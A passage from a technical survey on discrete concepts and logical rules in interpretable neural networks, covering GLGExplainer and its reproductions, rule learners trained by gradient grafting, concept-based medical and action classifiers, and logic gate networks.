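3. The program compares this vector with the prototypes and gives the piece a soft score for each.
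4. Argmax replaces the soft scores with a one-hot vector, and the straight-through estimator supplies the gradient.
5. An elementwise maximum combines the one-hot vectors of all the pieces in a graph into one row of 0s and 1s.
6. A surrogate network, which begins with the entropy-based layer of Barbiero and colleagues, learns to predict the original network's output from this row. The rows and the surrogate's outputs form the truth table for the rule.

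The first step already applies a threshold, and anything it removes can't appear in the rule. For the shapes and the hospital data, the program sorts the edge scores from high to low and cuts at the first drop of at least 40%. With scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30, it would keep the first three. For Mutagenicity, the researchers chose the threshold that best recovered chemical groups already known to matter, which would not be possible on a new problem.

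The soft scores in step 3 depend on the squared distance dⱼ between the piece's vector and each prototype j:

rⱼ = (dⱼ + 1)/(dⱼ + ε)

vⱼ = rⱼ / Σₗ rₗ

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 4 give ratios of 11, 2 and 1.25, and therefore scores of 0.77, 0.14 and 0.09. The ratio approaches 1 for distant prototypes, so a piece that is far from all of them gets nearly equal scores. Argmax still assigns it to one of them.

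Training adjusts the small graph network, the prototypes and the surrogate together, by minimising

L = L_match + 0.09 L₁ + 0.00099 L₂

L_match measures how badly the surrogate predicts the original network's output, which may differ from the correct label. It multiplies the usual classification loss by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the surrogate assigns to the original network's output. This factor is 0.01 for q = 0.9 and 0.25 for q = 0.5, so training concentrates on graphs where the surrogate predicts this output poorly. L₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest piece, and L₂ is the average squared distance from each piece to the nearest prototype. Together they keep the prototypes close to real examples, but no term requires the pieces assigned to one prototype to look alike.

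Azzolin and colleagues switched off the penalty that makes the entropy-based layer use few concepts. The truth table is small even without the penalty, because there are at most six prototypes.

### The extracted rules

The results on test data, averaged over five runs, were:

| Dataset | Prototypes | Original network's accuracy | Surrogate's fidelity | Formula accuracy | Concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
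| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 99% | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 86% | 81% | 79% | 100% |
| Hospital contacts | 4 | 86% | 85% | 85% | 78% |

The original networks' accuracies are single values, and the purity figures come from the best run. Purity is the share of a prototype's pieces that have its most common label, such as "house", averaged over the prototypes. The 100% for Mutagenicity is less impressive than it looks because any piece that matches no known chemical group is labelled "other", so a prototype for unrelated fragments can count as perfectly pure.

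The researchers chose the smallest number of prototypes that gave satisfactory fidelity and purity on validation data. For BAMultiShapes, going from two prototypes to six raised purity from 42% to 84%, but fidelity only from 93% to 95%. The surrogate could therefore imitate the original network well even when its prototypes mixed different shapes, so high fidelity is weak evidence that the concepts make sense.

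One of the six BAMultiShapes prototypes represented pieces that contained at least two shapes, and its presence alone was enough to put a graph in class 1. Because this concept already combined shapes, the raw formula had a single literal where a reader would expect "house AND grid". Azzolin and colleagues replaced this literal with the shapes it stood for when they presented the rule.

The published formulas also leave out negated literals to save space, which can mislead a reader. Mutagenicity has only two concepts, the nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) and "other", and the formulas are:

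mutagenic = nitro OR (other AND nitro)

not mutagenic = other

Read literally, a molecule with both concepts satisfies both rules. But any concept missing from a clause is implicitly negated, so the full rules are:

mutagenic = (nitro AND NOT other) OR (other AND nitro)

not mutagenic = other AND NOT nitro

The conflict disappears, and, as Azzolin and colleagues point out, the first rule shortens to "nitro". The whole explanation is therefore that the network classifies a molecule as mutagenic if one of its important pieces is a nitro group. Chemists associate nitro groups with mutations, but they also know other warning signs, such as three or more fused rings, which the rule has no concept for.

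The same omission affects BAMultiShapes. The formula for class 0 appears to accept any graph with a house, but the full version accepts such a graph only if no other prototype is present.

As mentioned earlier, the BAMultiShapes rule also reproduced the network's mistake with graphs that contain all three shapes. The network's accuracy on the training data was:

| Shapes in the graph | Correct class | Network's accuracy |
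|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| House | 0 | 100% |
| Grid | 0 | 85% |
| Wheel | 0 | 100% |
| House and grid | 1 | 100% |
| House and wheel | 1 | 98% |
| Grid and wheel | 1 | 100% |
| All three | 0 | 0% |

In effect, the network had learned "at least two shapes" instead of "exactly two". Its 99% test accuracy did not reflect this error, because graphs with all three shapes are rare and none were in the test set.

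The rule was less helpful with the network's other weakness, which was putting 15% of grid-only graphs in class 1. Its clause for a grid alone assigns all grid-only graphs to class 0, so it corrects the network's mistake without revealing it. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing the true rule for these artificial graphs. With real data, someone would have to recognise that a clause was wrong without that knowledge.

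### Training without rounding

To test whether step 4 matters, Azzolin and colleagues trained a version that passed the soft scores on without argmax. They write that rounding more than doubled fidelity, but also that fidelity was high without it. The first statement is about "the extracted formulas", while the second seems to be about the surrogate, so both could be true. On this reading, the surrogate imitates the original network well with or without rounding, but the written formula matches what the surrogate does only with rounding.

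Azzolin and colleagues suggest that a surrogate with soft scores also uses a piece's exact position among the prototypes, which the formula can't express. The scoring function may add to the problem. With six prototypes, the five more distant ones each have a ratio above 1, so the nearest needs a ratio above 5 to score more than 0.5, which requires a squared distance below 0.25. A piece further from its nearest prototype than that is assigned no concept at a threshold of 0.5, even though the surrogate received six informative scores.

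The surrogate's use of exact positions would also explain why the entropy penalty mentioned earlier did not work as well as rounding.

### Two attempts to repeat the results

*GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) tested GLGExplainer against a new method, GraphTrail. A node's final vector depends only on the tree of paths that lead out from it, up to as many steps as the network has layers. GraphTrail uses these trees, which are already discrete, so it doesn't need to round any concept scores. It ranks the trees by their Shapley values, which measure how much each tree contributes on average to the network's performance. It then searches for a short Boolean formula over the top-ranked trees that matches the network's outputs.

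Armgaan and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of graphs on which the formula itself, not a surrogate, gives the same output as the network. GraphTrail reached 87% on BAMultiShapes and 72% on Mutagenicity, while GLGExplainer reached 48% and 62%.

The different definition of fidelity can't explain the 48%. In the original experiment, the network was right on 99% of the BAMultiShapes test graphs and the formulas on 96%, so the two must have agreed on at least 95%. The conflict is less clear for Mutagenicity, where the same calculation gives a minimum agreement of only 65%. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not match the original ones, and give leakage of test data in the Mutagenicity dataset as one cause. They also found that the formulas changed with the choice of training data, and that two of the BAMultiShapes prototypes had no pieces assigned to them.

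The second attempt came from *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes a rival method. Geng and colleagues report that GLGExplainer's public code lacks the part that generates local explanations, so they had to add and tune PGExplainer. The results varied widely with the settings and the random seed. According to Geng and colleagues, GLGExplainer's developers confirmed that they too had struggled to reproduce the results consistently, because training involves so much randomness.

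### Testing the subgraphs that users see

Both groups also object to how GLGExplainer presents its concepts. A piece belongs to a concept if it is closer to that concept's prototype than to any other, and the user sees only a picture of the piece nearest the prototype. If the other pieces look different, the picture is misleading, but this doesn't affect a fidelity score computed from the prototypes.

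Armgaan and colleagues tested this by counting a concept as present only if the input graph contained the example subgraph. GLGExplainer's fidelity fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 48% to 0% on BAMultiShapes.

Geng and colleagues use a similar test, which they call data-grounded fidelity. For each test graph G, a program looks for the subgraphs in the rules, works out which class rules are true, and compares the result with the network's output:

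Fid_D = Σ w(G) m(G) / Σ w(G)

Here m(G) is 1 if the rule for the network's predicted class is true and all other class rules are false, and 0 otherwise. The weight w(G) is larger for graphs from rarer classes, so that a common class doesn't dominate the score.

A graph that satisfies no rule, or the rules of two classes, therefore counts as an error. With two classes, only one of the four possible outcomes is correct, so two rules that were each true at random half the time would score about 25%, not 50%. One of GLGExplainer's explanations for Mutagenicity allows such errors because it uses one subgraph for one class and a larger subgraph containing it for the other. Any molecule with the larger subgraph also has the smaller one, so both rules can be true at once.

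Geng and colleagues computed fidelity both ways for the two older methods. BBBP contains molecules that may or may not cross the blood-brain barrier, NCI1 contains molecules tested against cancer, and the IMDB graphs show which actors appeared together in films.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, from concepts | GLGExplainer, data-grounded | GraphTrail, from concepts | GraphTrail, data-grounded | LogicXGNN, data-grounded |
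|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.50% | 31.09% | 84.67% | 79.82% | 82.67% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.16% | 38.98% | 73.90% | 65.93% | 81.36% |
| BBBP | 52.50% | no rules | 97.17% | 50.00% | 85.32% |
| NCI1 | 58.09% | 9.61% | 68.70% | 60.04% | 73.81% |
| IMDB | 53.50% | 0.00% | 66.67% | 35.35% | 74.16% |

GraphTrail's drop on BBBP is partly due to a programming error. The code that draws its subgraphs attaches atom types to the wrong nodes, as Armgaan and colleagues acknowledged, and none of the BBBP subgraphs was chemically possible. GraphTrail also produces a rule for only one class and assigns any graph that doesn't match it to the second class. Since no molecule contained the impossible subgraphs, every molecule was assigned to the second class. Only the molecules that belonged there were classified correctly, so the score was exactly 50% after weighting.

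The stricter test is reasonable if people are meant to apply the rules themselves. A chemist who reads a rule will look for the pictured fragment in a molecule, not run PGExplainer and measure distances to prototypes. But exact matching can be too strict. If the example for "house" includes an extra edge, a house without that edge won't match.

The gap between GLGExplainer and LogicXGNN may be misleading for other reasons too. Much of it appears even without the stricter test. When Geng and colleagues computed fidelity from the concepts, GLGExplainer scored 57.5% on BAMultiShapes, compared with 96% in the original experiment. They describe their reproduction as close to the original results, but it is much closer to what Armgaan and colleagues found. They also explained a weaker network, which classified 80.5% of BAMultiShapes graphs correctly, compared with 99% in the original experiment.

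The comparison also favours LogicXGNN in some respects. Geng and colleagues ran it themselves, although they consulted the developers of both older methods. They used default settings for those methods but reported LogicXGNN's best result across several rule lengths. The older methods needed an exact subgraph match, but a LogicXGNN concept could also count as present if a subgraph had the right shape and met a learned condition on its features. Even so, two competing groups independently found that GLGExplainer's rules work much worse with the pictured subgraphs than with the prototypes.

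A high data-grounded score can also be uninformative if the network is inaccurate. Two other types of network that Geng and colleagues tested were only 47.5% accurate on BAMultiShapes, yet LogicXGNN explained both with 100% fidelity. Those networks probably gave almost every graph the same output, which a rule can easily match.

### Thresholds from decision trees

LogicXGNN chooses its thresholds after the network is trained, so it needs no gradient through them. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output for each graph from the final vector the network computes for that graph. Each split in the tree tests whether one entry of the vector exceeds a threshold, so fitting the tree selects the most informative entries and a threshold for each.

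A graph's vector is the average of its nodes' vectors, and LogicXGNN applies the same thresholds to every node. This gives each node a short string of 0s and 1s. LogicXGNN pairs the string with a code for the shape of the node's surroundings, and each distinct pair becomes a concept. A concept is present in a graph if at least one node has it. As in GLGExplainer, discretisation happens before pooling, and the number of nodes with each concept is lost.

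A threshold that suits the average may not suit individual nodes. In an example from the paper, the threshold is 0.18. Two nodes with values of 0.50 and 0 would average 0.25, which is above the threshold, even though the second node is below it.

A second decision tree predicts the network's output from the concepts, and each path through it becomes a clause. Every graph follows exactly one path, so exactly one class's rule is true for it. LogicXGNN therefore avoids the ambiguity that accounts for many of GLGExplainer's errors.

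Further trees translate the concepts into features of the input, such as "the central node is of type A". In the paper's small example, the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours. For molecules, the program also shows several common subgraphs for each concept instead of one.

On real problems the rules are much longer. With a tree of depth 5, the rule for class 0 of BAMultiShapes has ten clauses and uses concepts with numbers as high as 4,495. Geng and colleagues report that the tree recovers the complete "two shapes" rule only at depth 10. Some of the published rules could be shorter. The one for non-mutagenic molecules includes these two clauses, where each p is a concept:

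(NOT p₂ AND NOT p₂₀ AND NOT p₁) OR (NOT p₂ AND NOT p₂₀ AND p₁)

These merge into "NOT p₂ AND NOT p₂₀".

LogicXGNN's explanations were also more stable. When Geng and colleagues ran each method three times on Mutagenicity, 67% of LogicXGNN's subgraphs appeared in all three runs, compared with 40% for GLGExplainer and 38% for GraphTrail. (These are shares of the largest set of subgraphs from any one run.)

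### Reconstructing scores, or replacing the network

A rule that predicts only the network's chosen class leaves out how close the decision was. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) presents TreeX, a method that aims to reproduce the network's raw score for every class. TreeX groups similar node vectors into clusters, treats each cluster as a concept and learns rules over these concepts. It gives each rule a vector, adds up the weighted vectors of the active rules, and feeds the sum into the trained network's final classifier. Removing one rule then shows how much it raised or lowered each class's score.

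TreeX predicted the same class as the network for 89.0% of BAMultiShapes graphs, 80.4% of Mutagenicity molecules and 74.2% of NCI1 molecules. Lu and colleagues compare these figures with LogicXGNN's data-grounded fidelity and call the two measures equivalent, but they differ. TreeX identifies concepts by finding the nearest cluster, not by looking for the subgraph shown to the user, and its measure doesn't give extra weight to rarer classes. The scores for the other methods come from Geng and colleagues' paper, not from new runs. The 89.0% is therefore not evidence that people could apply TreeX's rules more reliably than LogicXGNN's.

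*Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) goes further and does without the neural network. Its method, SymGraph, builds concepts directly from the shapes and features in the input graphs and classifies the graphs with decision trees. It also counts how often each concept occurs, so its rules can include conditions such as "at least two rings", which GLGExplainer's pooled rows can't represent. The decision trees' rules are the classifier itself, so there is no separate network whose behaviour they might fail to match.

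## Learning the rules themselves as discrete layers

A neural network can also classify directly with its rules, as SymGraph does, if it learns the rules and concepts together. The rule weights must then be 0 or 1, so the missing gradient is a problem for both the concepts and the rules.

### Logical layers

The Rule-based Representation Learner of Wang and colleagues consists mainly of logical layers. Each logical layer contains AND nodes and OR nodes, and each node has a weight of 1 for every input its rule includes and 0 for every other input. OR nodes stacked on AND nodes produce rules in DNF. AND nodes stacked on OR nodes produce rules in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is sometimes much shorter. For example, the ten-pair rule (a₁ OR a₂) AND (a₃ OR a₄) AND … AND (a₁₉ OR a₂₀) has 20 literals in CNF and 10,240 in DNF.

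The last layer is an ordinary linear layer with continuous weights. Each true rule adds a weight to each class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. A reader therefore has to add up the weights of all the true rules to know the prediction.

For training, the network also has a continuous version, in which each weight wⱼ and input hⱼ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

AND(h, w) = ∏ⱼ [1 − wⱼ(1 − hⱼ)]

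OR(h, w) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − wⱼhⱼ)

An input with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. When all values are 0 or 1, the formulas agree with ordinary logic.

Suppose an AND node has weights of 0.9 for a bone spur, 0.8 for a narrowed joint space and 0.2 for calcium deposits. The rounded weights are 1, 1 and 0, so the discrete rule is "spur AND narrowed". The two versions compare as follows:

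| Signs in the x-ray | Discrete output | Continuous output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Spur and narrowing | 1 | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Spur only | 0 | 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| None | 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 |

Products like these can make gradients too small for training when a node has many inputs. The derivative of the AND formula with respect to one weight is −(1 − hⱼ) times all the other factors, none of which exceeds 1. If 100 concepts are absent and each has a weight of 0.1, the derivative's magnitude is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003.

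Wang and colleagues therefore pass the product v through the function 1/(1 − ln v), which still maps 1 to 1 and 0 to 0 but approaches 0 much more slowly. In the example, this increases the derivative about 280 times, to about 0.008. In their experiments, the plain products failed on a dataset with 561 features but worked on one with 4,714 features, where fewer than 30 features are 1 in any example and the others contribute factors of 1 to an OR node.

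### Gradient grafting

The straight-through estimator would run the network with rounded weights and use the derivatives of the product formula at those weights. Suppose an x-ray shows none of the three signs, but the node's output should be 1. The derivative for the spur weight contains the factor for narrowing, which is 1 − 1 × (1 − 0) = 0. The derivatives for the other two weights are also 0. All the derivatives are 0 whenever a discrete AND node includes two or more absent concepts, because changing one weight alone can't make the node true.

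Gradient grafting, which Wang and colleagues introduced, uses two copies of the network that share their weights. The discrete copy rounds them and the continuous copy doesn't. The program measures the loss on the discrete copy, takes the gradient at its output, and hands that gradient to the continuous copy, where backpropagation continues. A weight w changes by

−η × dL(Ȳ)/dȲ × dŶ/dw

where η is the step size, Ȳ the discrete output and Ŷ the continuous output. For the x-ray above, a squared-error loss gives dL/dȲ = 2(0 − 1) = −2, and the gradients are:

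| Weight | Slope of the continuous output | Straight-through gradient | Grafted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur, 0.9 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Narrowing, 0.8 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Deposits, 0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |

Grafting correctly lowers all three weights, while the straight-through estimator leaves them unchanged. Grafting also stops changing the weights when the discrete copy is right. For example, if an x-ray shows a spur and narrowing and the correct output is 1, the discrete loss is zero. Ordinary training of the continuous copy would keep lowering the weight for deposits, because that copy outputs only 0.8.

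The straight-through estimator and grafting both take the loss from the discrete network. The straight-through estimator measures the slope at the rounded weights, while grafting measures it at the unrounded weights and so requires a second forward pass.

A theoretical objection to grafting is that it multiplies slopes from two different functions, and the result is not the gradient of any single loss. For a true gradient, the predicted changes in loss add up to zero around any closed path. Take an AND node over two absent concepts, with a correct output of 1. While both weights are below 0.5, the discrete output is right and the grafted gradient is zero. Once either weight passes 0.5, the gradient becomes −2 times the slope of (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂). If the weights move from (0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.6, 0.4), then (0.6, 0) and back to (0.4, 0), the predicted changes add up to −0.4. The usual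 argument that small enough steps lower the loss therefore doesn't apply, and training could in principle cycle. The straight-through estimator generally has the same defect, so support for either method has to come from experiments.

Wang and colleagues compared training losses on three datasets. Grafting converged faster and more steadily than three other methods on all of them, and the straight-through version did not converge. Across 13 datasets, the finished rule learner had an average rank of 2.77 among 12 models. That put it level with LightGBM and just behind XGBoost (2.69), which both combine hundreds of decision trees. The next-best rule learner averaged 7.08.

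Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* that grafting becomes less reliable as layers are added. Its gradients are useful only while the continuous and discrete copies give similar outputs, and small differences grow from layer to layer. If five nodes output 0.8 in the continuous copy and 1 in the discrete copy, an AND node that includes all five with a weight of 1 outputs 0.33 and 1 respectively. Their remedy, hierarchical grafting, feeds each continuous layer the discrete outputs of the previous layer and grafts the gradient at every layer.

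The straight-through estimator can also train rule layers that don't use products. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, use −1 and 1 for false and true, the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR. When several inputs tie for the minimum, each gets an equal share of the gradient, so two absent concepts no longer block each other's gradients. On the same 13 datasets, their network scored slightly higher on average than the Rule-based Representation Learner (0.857 against 0.851, out of 1).

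Wei and Zhu also tested whether the two networks could recover known rules from 50,000 artificial examples. For the rule (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT x₃, their network found "x₁ AND NOT x₃" and "x₂ AND NOT x₃", which together are equivalent to the original rule. The older network found three rules without any negation, the first of which was "x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃". It has no built-in NOT, but adding a simple form of negation didn't help it recover the rule. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ in whether they learn the correct rules.

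### Rules for images and movements

The Rule-based Representation Learner works on tabular data. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds an image network in front. Its Concept Rule Learner predicts concept scores from a medical image, rounds them to 0 or 1 and passes them to two logical layers. Training it requires the straight-through estimator for the rounding and grafting for the rules.

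The method was tested on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and on microscope images of five types of white blood cell. The rules for malignant lesions involve ulcers, crusts and telangiectasia (visible small blood vessels). For the white blood cells, the rules associate lymphocytes with a round nucleus that takes up much of the cell, and neutrophils with pink granules and dense chromatin. These associations match medical knowledge.

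The next table compares the model's accuracy with that of ordinary concept bottleneck models. It also includes LogicCBM, another model that adds logic to a concept bottleneck:

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Soft bottleneck | Hard bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Rule Learner | Skin lesions | 76.0% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Concept Rule Learner | White blood cells | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| LogicCBM | Bird species | 81.1% | 75.2% | 63.6% |
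| LogicCBM | Animals | 90.0% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| LogicCBM | CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 68.5% | 55.4% | 47.4% |

The Concept Rule Learner recovered most of the accuracy that the hard bottleneck had lost on skin lesions. On a second collection of skin photographs, which none of the models had trained on, it reached 73.5% accuracy, against 62.4% for the soft model and 63.8% for the hard one. Its lead in F1 score was smaller, at 63.4% against 59.7% for the next-best model, so part of the accuracy gain may come from the more common diagnosis.

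The model's concept predictions are a weak point. On the original skin photographs, their average F1 score was only 52.4%. Their accuracy was much higher, at 92.8%, probably because most concepts are absent from most photographs. A medically sound rule about ulcers can still fail if the network often misses ulcers.

Ilyas, Mehta and Ge (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, apply the same design to movement. Their model, REASON, receives the positions of a person's joints over time. It predicts 74 concepts, such as "arm raise" and "motion upward", rounds them at 0.5 and combines them in logical layers that it trains by grafting. One of the rules for brushing teeth, with a weight of 0.37, is:

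duration sustained AND hand grasp AND NOT head static

The rules reduce accuracy slightly or not at all. On a benchmark with 60 actions, REASON correctly classified 94.3% of clips of people not seen in training, compared with 93.7% for Hyper-GCN, an opaque network. With 120 actions, the figures were 90.1% and 90.9%.

In a separate series of tests on the 120-action benchmark, Ilyas and colleagues found that removing negation cut accuracy from 87.3% to 49.9%. They explain that many actions depend on something being absent. Standing, for example, depends on the legs not walking. The network could also express absence by giving a rule a negative weight in the final layer, but it evidently didn't learn to do this well.

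The concept labels in REASON come from the action labels, which makes its rules harder to interpret. With the help of language models, the researchers listed concepts for each action and made sure no two lists were the same. Every clip of jumping gets the same concept labels, whether or not the person swings their arms. A network could learn to recognise the action first and output the matching list, and the rules would look just as sensible.

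In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) use small logical units instead of long ANDs and ORs. Each unit takes two concepts and learns how to combine them. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible logical functions of two inputs, because the truth table has four rows and each row can output 0 or 1. These functions include AND, OR, "if A then B" and exclusive OR (XOR), which is true if exactly one input is true. The unit computes a continuous version of all 16, weights them and passes on the largest result. A linear layer then adds up the units' outputs for each class.

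One unit that helps to identify the grasshopper sparrow is "grey primary colour XOR olive belly". Another, for the ringed kingfisher, is "if the wing is spotted, the upper parts are black". The second is also true of every bird without spotted wings, so it describes a kingfisher only in combination with other units. Vemuri and colleagues found that accuracy on birds fell from 81.1% to 63.3% when they removed the richer gates and kept only AND, OR and six simpler ones. Which concepts a unit combined mattered much less, since random pairs worked as well as learned ones.

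LogicCBM keeps its concept scores and gate outputs continuous, so its high accuracy is not evidence for discrete rules. It computes XOR as a + b − 2ab. If a bird scores 0.7 for grey and 0.6 for an olive belly, the gate outputs 0.46. Rounding both scores to 1 first would give 0, so a person who reads the gate as ordinary logic would expect it to contribute nothing.

### Choosing a rule for each input

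Another kind of model uses a neural network to supply a different rule for each input. Deep Concept Reasoner (2023), for example, generates a fuzzy rule and applies it to the input's concepts. The rule explains the individual answer, but *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can inspect the model's overall behaviour in advance, because a new input can always produce a rule that no one has seen.

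Their alternative, Concept-based Memory Reasoner, has a fixed rulebook. It works in four steps:

1. One network predicts the concepts in the image.
2. A second network, the selector, looks at the image and chooses a rule from the rulebook.
3. For each concept, the rule specifies one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent or it is irrelevant. The program finds each role by argmax.
4. The program checks the rule against the predicted concepts, and the result is the answer.

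If a narrowed joint space has the role "present", deposits "absent" and a bone spur "irrelevant", the rule is "narrowed AND NOT deposits". Training doesn't need a gradient estimator, because the program adds up the probabilities of all the rules in the rulebook instead of sampling one. The roles are also probabilities during training, and argmax picks one role for each concept only when someone uses or reads the rulebook.

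A fixed rulebook lets people check the model's behaviour before using it. In a test on photographs of celebrities, every rule for wavy hair that could be true contained "NOT bald". This proves that the model will never assign wavy hair to a face it classifies as bald, whichever rule the selector picks. The proof doesn't cover bald faces that the concept predictor fails to classify as bald.

The selector is still an opaque network, and Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for it to produce either answer, whatever the concepts' values. One rule is always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent. To answer yes, the selector picks the first. To answer no, it picks the second if any concept is absent and the third otherwise. When the selector works this way, the concepts don't explain the answer. Debot and colleagues discourage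 such rulebooks with a training term that favours rules resembling the concepts of typical positive examples. A reader can also spot such rulebooks by looking at the rules.

The accuracy figures also show the selector's influence. In the celebrity test, the models had to predict three attributes correctly from a set of hard concepts that left out useful information. A concept bottleneck model with a multi-layer label predictor did so for 49.9% of the photographs, Concept-based Memory Reasoner for 63.6% and a network without concepts for 65.7%. Concept-based Memory Reasoner's 13.7-point lead over the bottleneck model can hardly have come from the hard concepts, so the selector must have used other information in the photographs.

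Deep Concept Reasoner scored 39.3%. It normally works with a vector for each concept, so switching to hard concepts may have put it at a disadvantage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it came within a percentage point of the Concept Rule Learner on both medical tasks.

The models differ in how much a person can check before using them:

| Model | What stays continuous in use | What a person can inspect beforehand |
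|---|---|---|
| Rule-based Representation Learner | Weights of the rules | All rules and their weights |
| Concept Rule Learner, REASON | Concept predictor, weights of the rules | All rules and their weights |
| LogicCBM | Concept predictor, concept scores, gate outputs, weights | The preferred gates, but not their exact effect |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Concept predictor, rule writer, fuzzy rule values | Only rules for inputs already tried |
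| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | Concept predictor, selector | All rules, but not which one an input will get |

### The gap in logic gate networks

Logic gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, are the most fully discrete of these approaches. Each unit takes two inputs, usually from randomly chosen units in the layer before, and applies one of the 16 two-input truth tables. The finished network consists only of these gates, and it predicts the class with the most 1s in its share of the last layer. The aim is speed, since computer chips are built from the same kind of gates.

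In standard training, each unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates, and argmax picks one gate per unit at the end. Suppose a unit gives AND a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4. For the inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 0.4 during training and 0 after argmax picks AND. These differences can add up over the layers. The resulting difference in accuracy between the continuous network and its rounded version is the discretisation gap.

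In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy gap caused by rounding on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With standard training, the gap can be about three percentage points, and it grew as they added layers. They then chose each unit's gate by straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, which combines random noise with a hard forward pass. This cut the gap by 98% and reached the standard network's best accuracy 4.5 times faster, because training needed 4.75 times fewer steps, though each took about 5% longer.

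To separate the effects of the noise and the hard forward pass, Yousefi and colleagues also trained a network with only the noise. The noise alone sped up training and narrowed the gap. Adding the hard forward pass narrowed the gap further but slowed training slightly. They didn't test hard choices without noise, so the comparison doesn't show how well plain straight-through training would have worked.

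Yousefi and colleagues' explanation for the effect of the noise is that it steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights, such as rounding, does little harm. They prove that averaging over the noise adds approximately

(π²/12τ²) × tr(H)

to the loss, where τ is the temperature and tr(H) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives, a measure of curvature. The approximation is best at high temperatures, but the method worked best at temperatures between about 0.1 and 1, so the formula is a plausible explanation more than a precise account. Measurements of the curvature did follow the predicted pattern, with lower values at lower temperatures.

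The noise also made units favour a single gate. Standard training left 49.81% of units "unused", while training with noise left none. An unused unit's weights are still spread over the 16 gates about as evenly as before training. Argmax therefore chooses between gates with similar weights, and the choice can be almost arbitrary.

### When the most likely gate is the wrong one

A discrete network with a small discretisation gap may still not be the best one available. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) distinguishes this gap from the discrete optimality gap, which is how much worse the argmax network performs than the best possible choice of gates. Gerlach proves that the optimality gap can stay large even if the continuous network is perfect and every unit puts almost all its probability on one gate.

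For example, suppose 1,000 units each give a weight of 0.99 to the gate that always outputs 0 and 0.01 to the gate that always outputs 1, and the correct total is 10. The continuous network is exactly right, because 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Argmax picks "always 0" for every unit, so the total becomes 0. Setting any ten units to "always 1" instead would give the correct total, but this can't be inferred from any single unit's weights.

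Gerlach's remedy is to estimate how each choice would affect the loss. The score of a gate is

(slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output) × (the gate's output − the current output)

averaged over a batch of examples. If the current output is 0.4, AND would output 0 and the slope is −0.5, the score is −0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.2, which predicts that switching to AND would raise the loss by 0.2. The slopes are already available from backpropagation, so the scores cost little to compute.

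Gerlach tested the scores on CIFAR-10 by fixing one gate at a time and measuring the change in loss. The certainty of a unit's gate choice was a poor predictor of the effect of fixing it, but the score of the argmax gate predicted the effect well, including whether the loss would rise or fall. Picking the gate with the lowest score often increased the loss, because such a gate can change the unit's output a lot and a slope-based estimate is reliable only for small changes.

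The method therefore keeps argmax and uses the score to decide when to apply it. It fixes a unit's gate only after a running average of the score has been negative for several checks in a row, while the rest of the network keeps training and can adapt. The same precaution would suit a concept model that rounds its concepts one by one.

### Discrete but not readable

Yousefi and colleagues' network has 12 layers of 256,000 gates each, or about three million in total. Each gate is a very simple rule, and a program can compute exactly what the network will do with any input, but the network as a whole is hard for a person to read. A gate in the last layer can depend on 2¹² = 4,096 inputs, so its full truth table could have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ rows, and each class score counts the 1s from 25,600 such gates. The inputs also record facts such as whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold, rather than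 concepts, so even a short rule built from them would mean little to a person.

Networks with named inputs can also become too large to read. Wang and colleagues found that their bank-marketing model, when lightly penalised for complexity, had many rules with small weights that only fine-tuned the score. They suggest reading the rules with large weights first. The highest-weighted rule for customers likely to open a term deposit has five conditions: a balance between −122.5 and 2,606.1, being married, fewer than five contacts in the current campaign, at least one contact before it, and a successful previous campaign. A stronger penalty left few enough rules to read in full but made the model less accurate.

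## Discrete concepts and rules in language models

Language models are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a vector. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each vector separately.

Nobody has a list of all the concepts a language model represents in these vectors, whereas a bird classifier can learn from 112 attributes that people have labelled. Researchers therefore have to let a network learn its own discrete concepts and then work out what they mean.

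### Codebook Features

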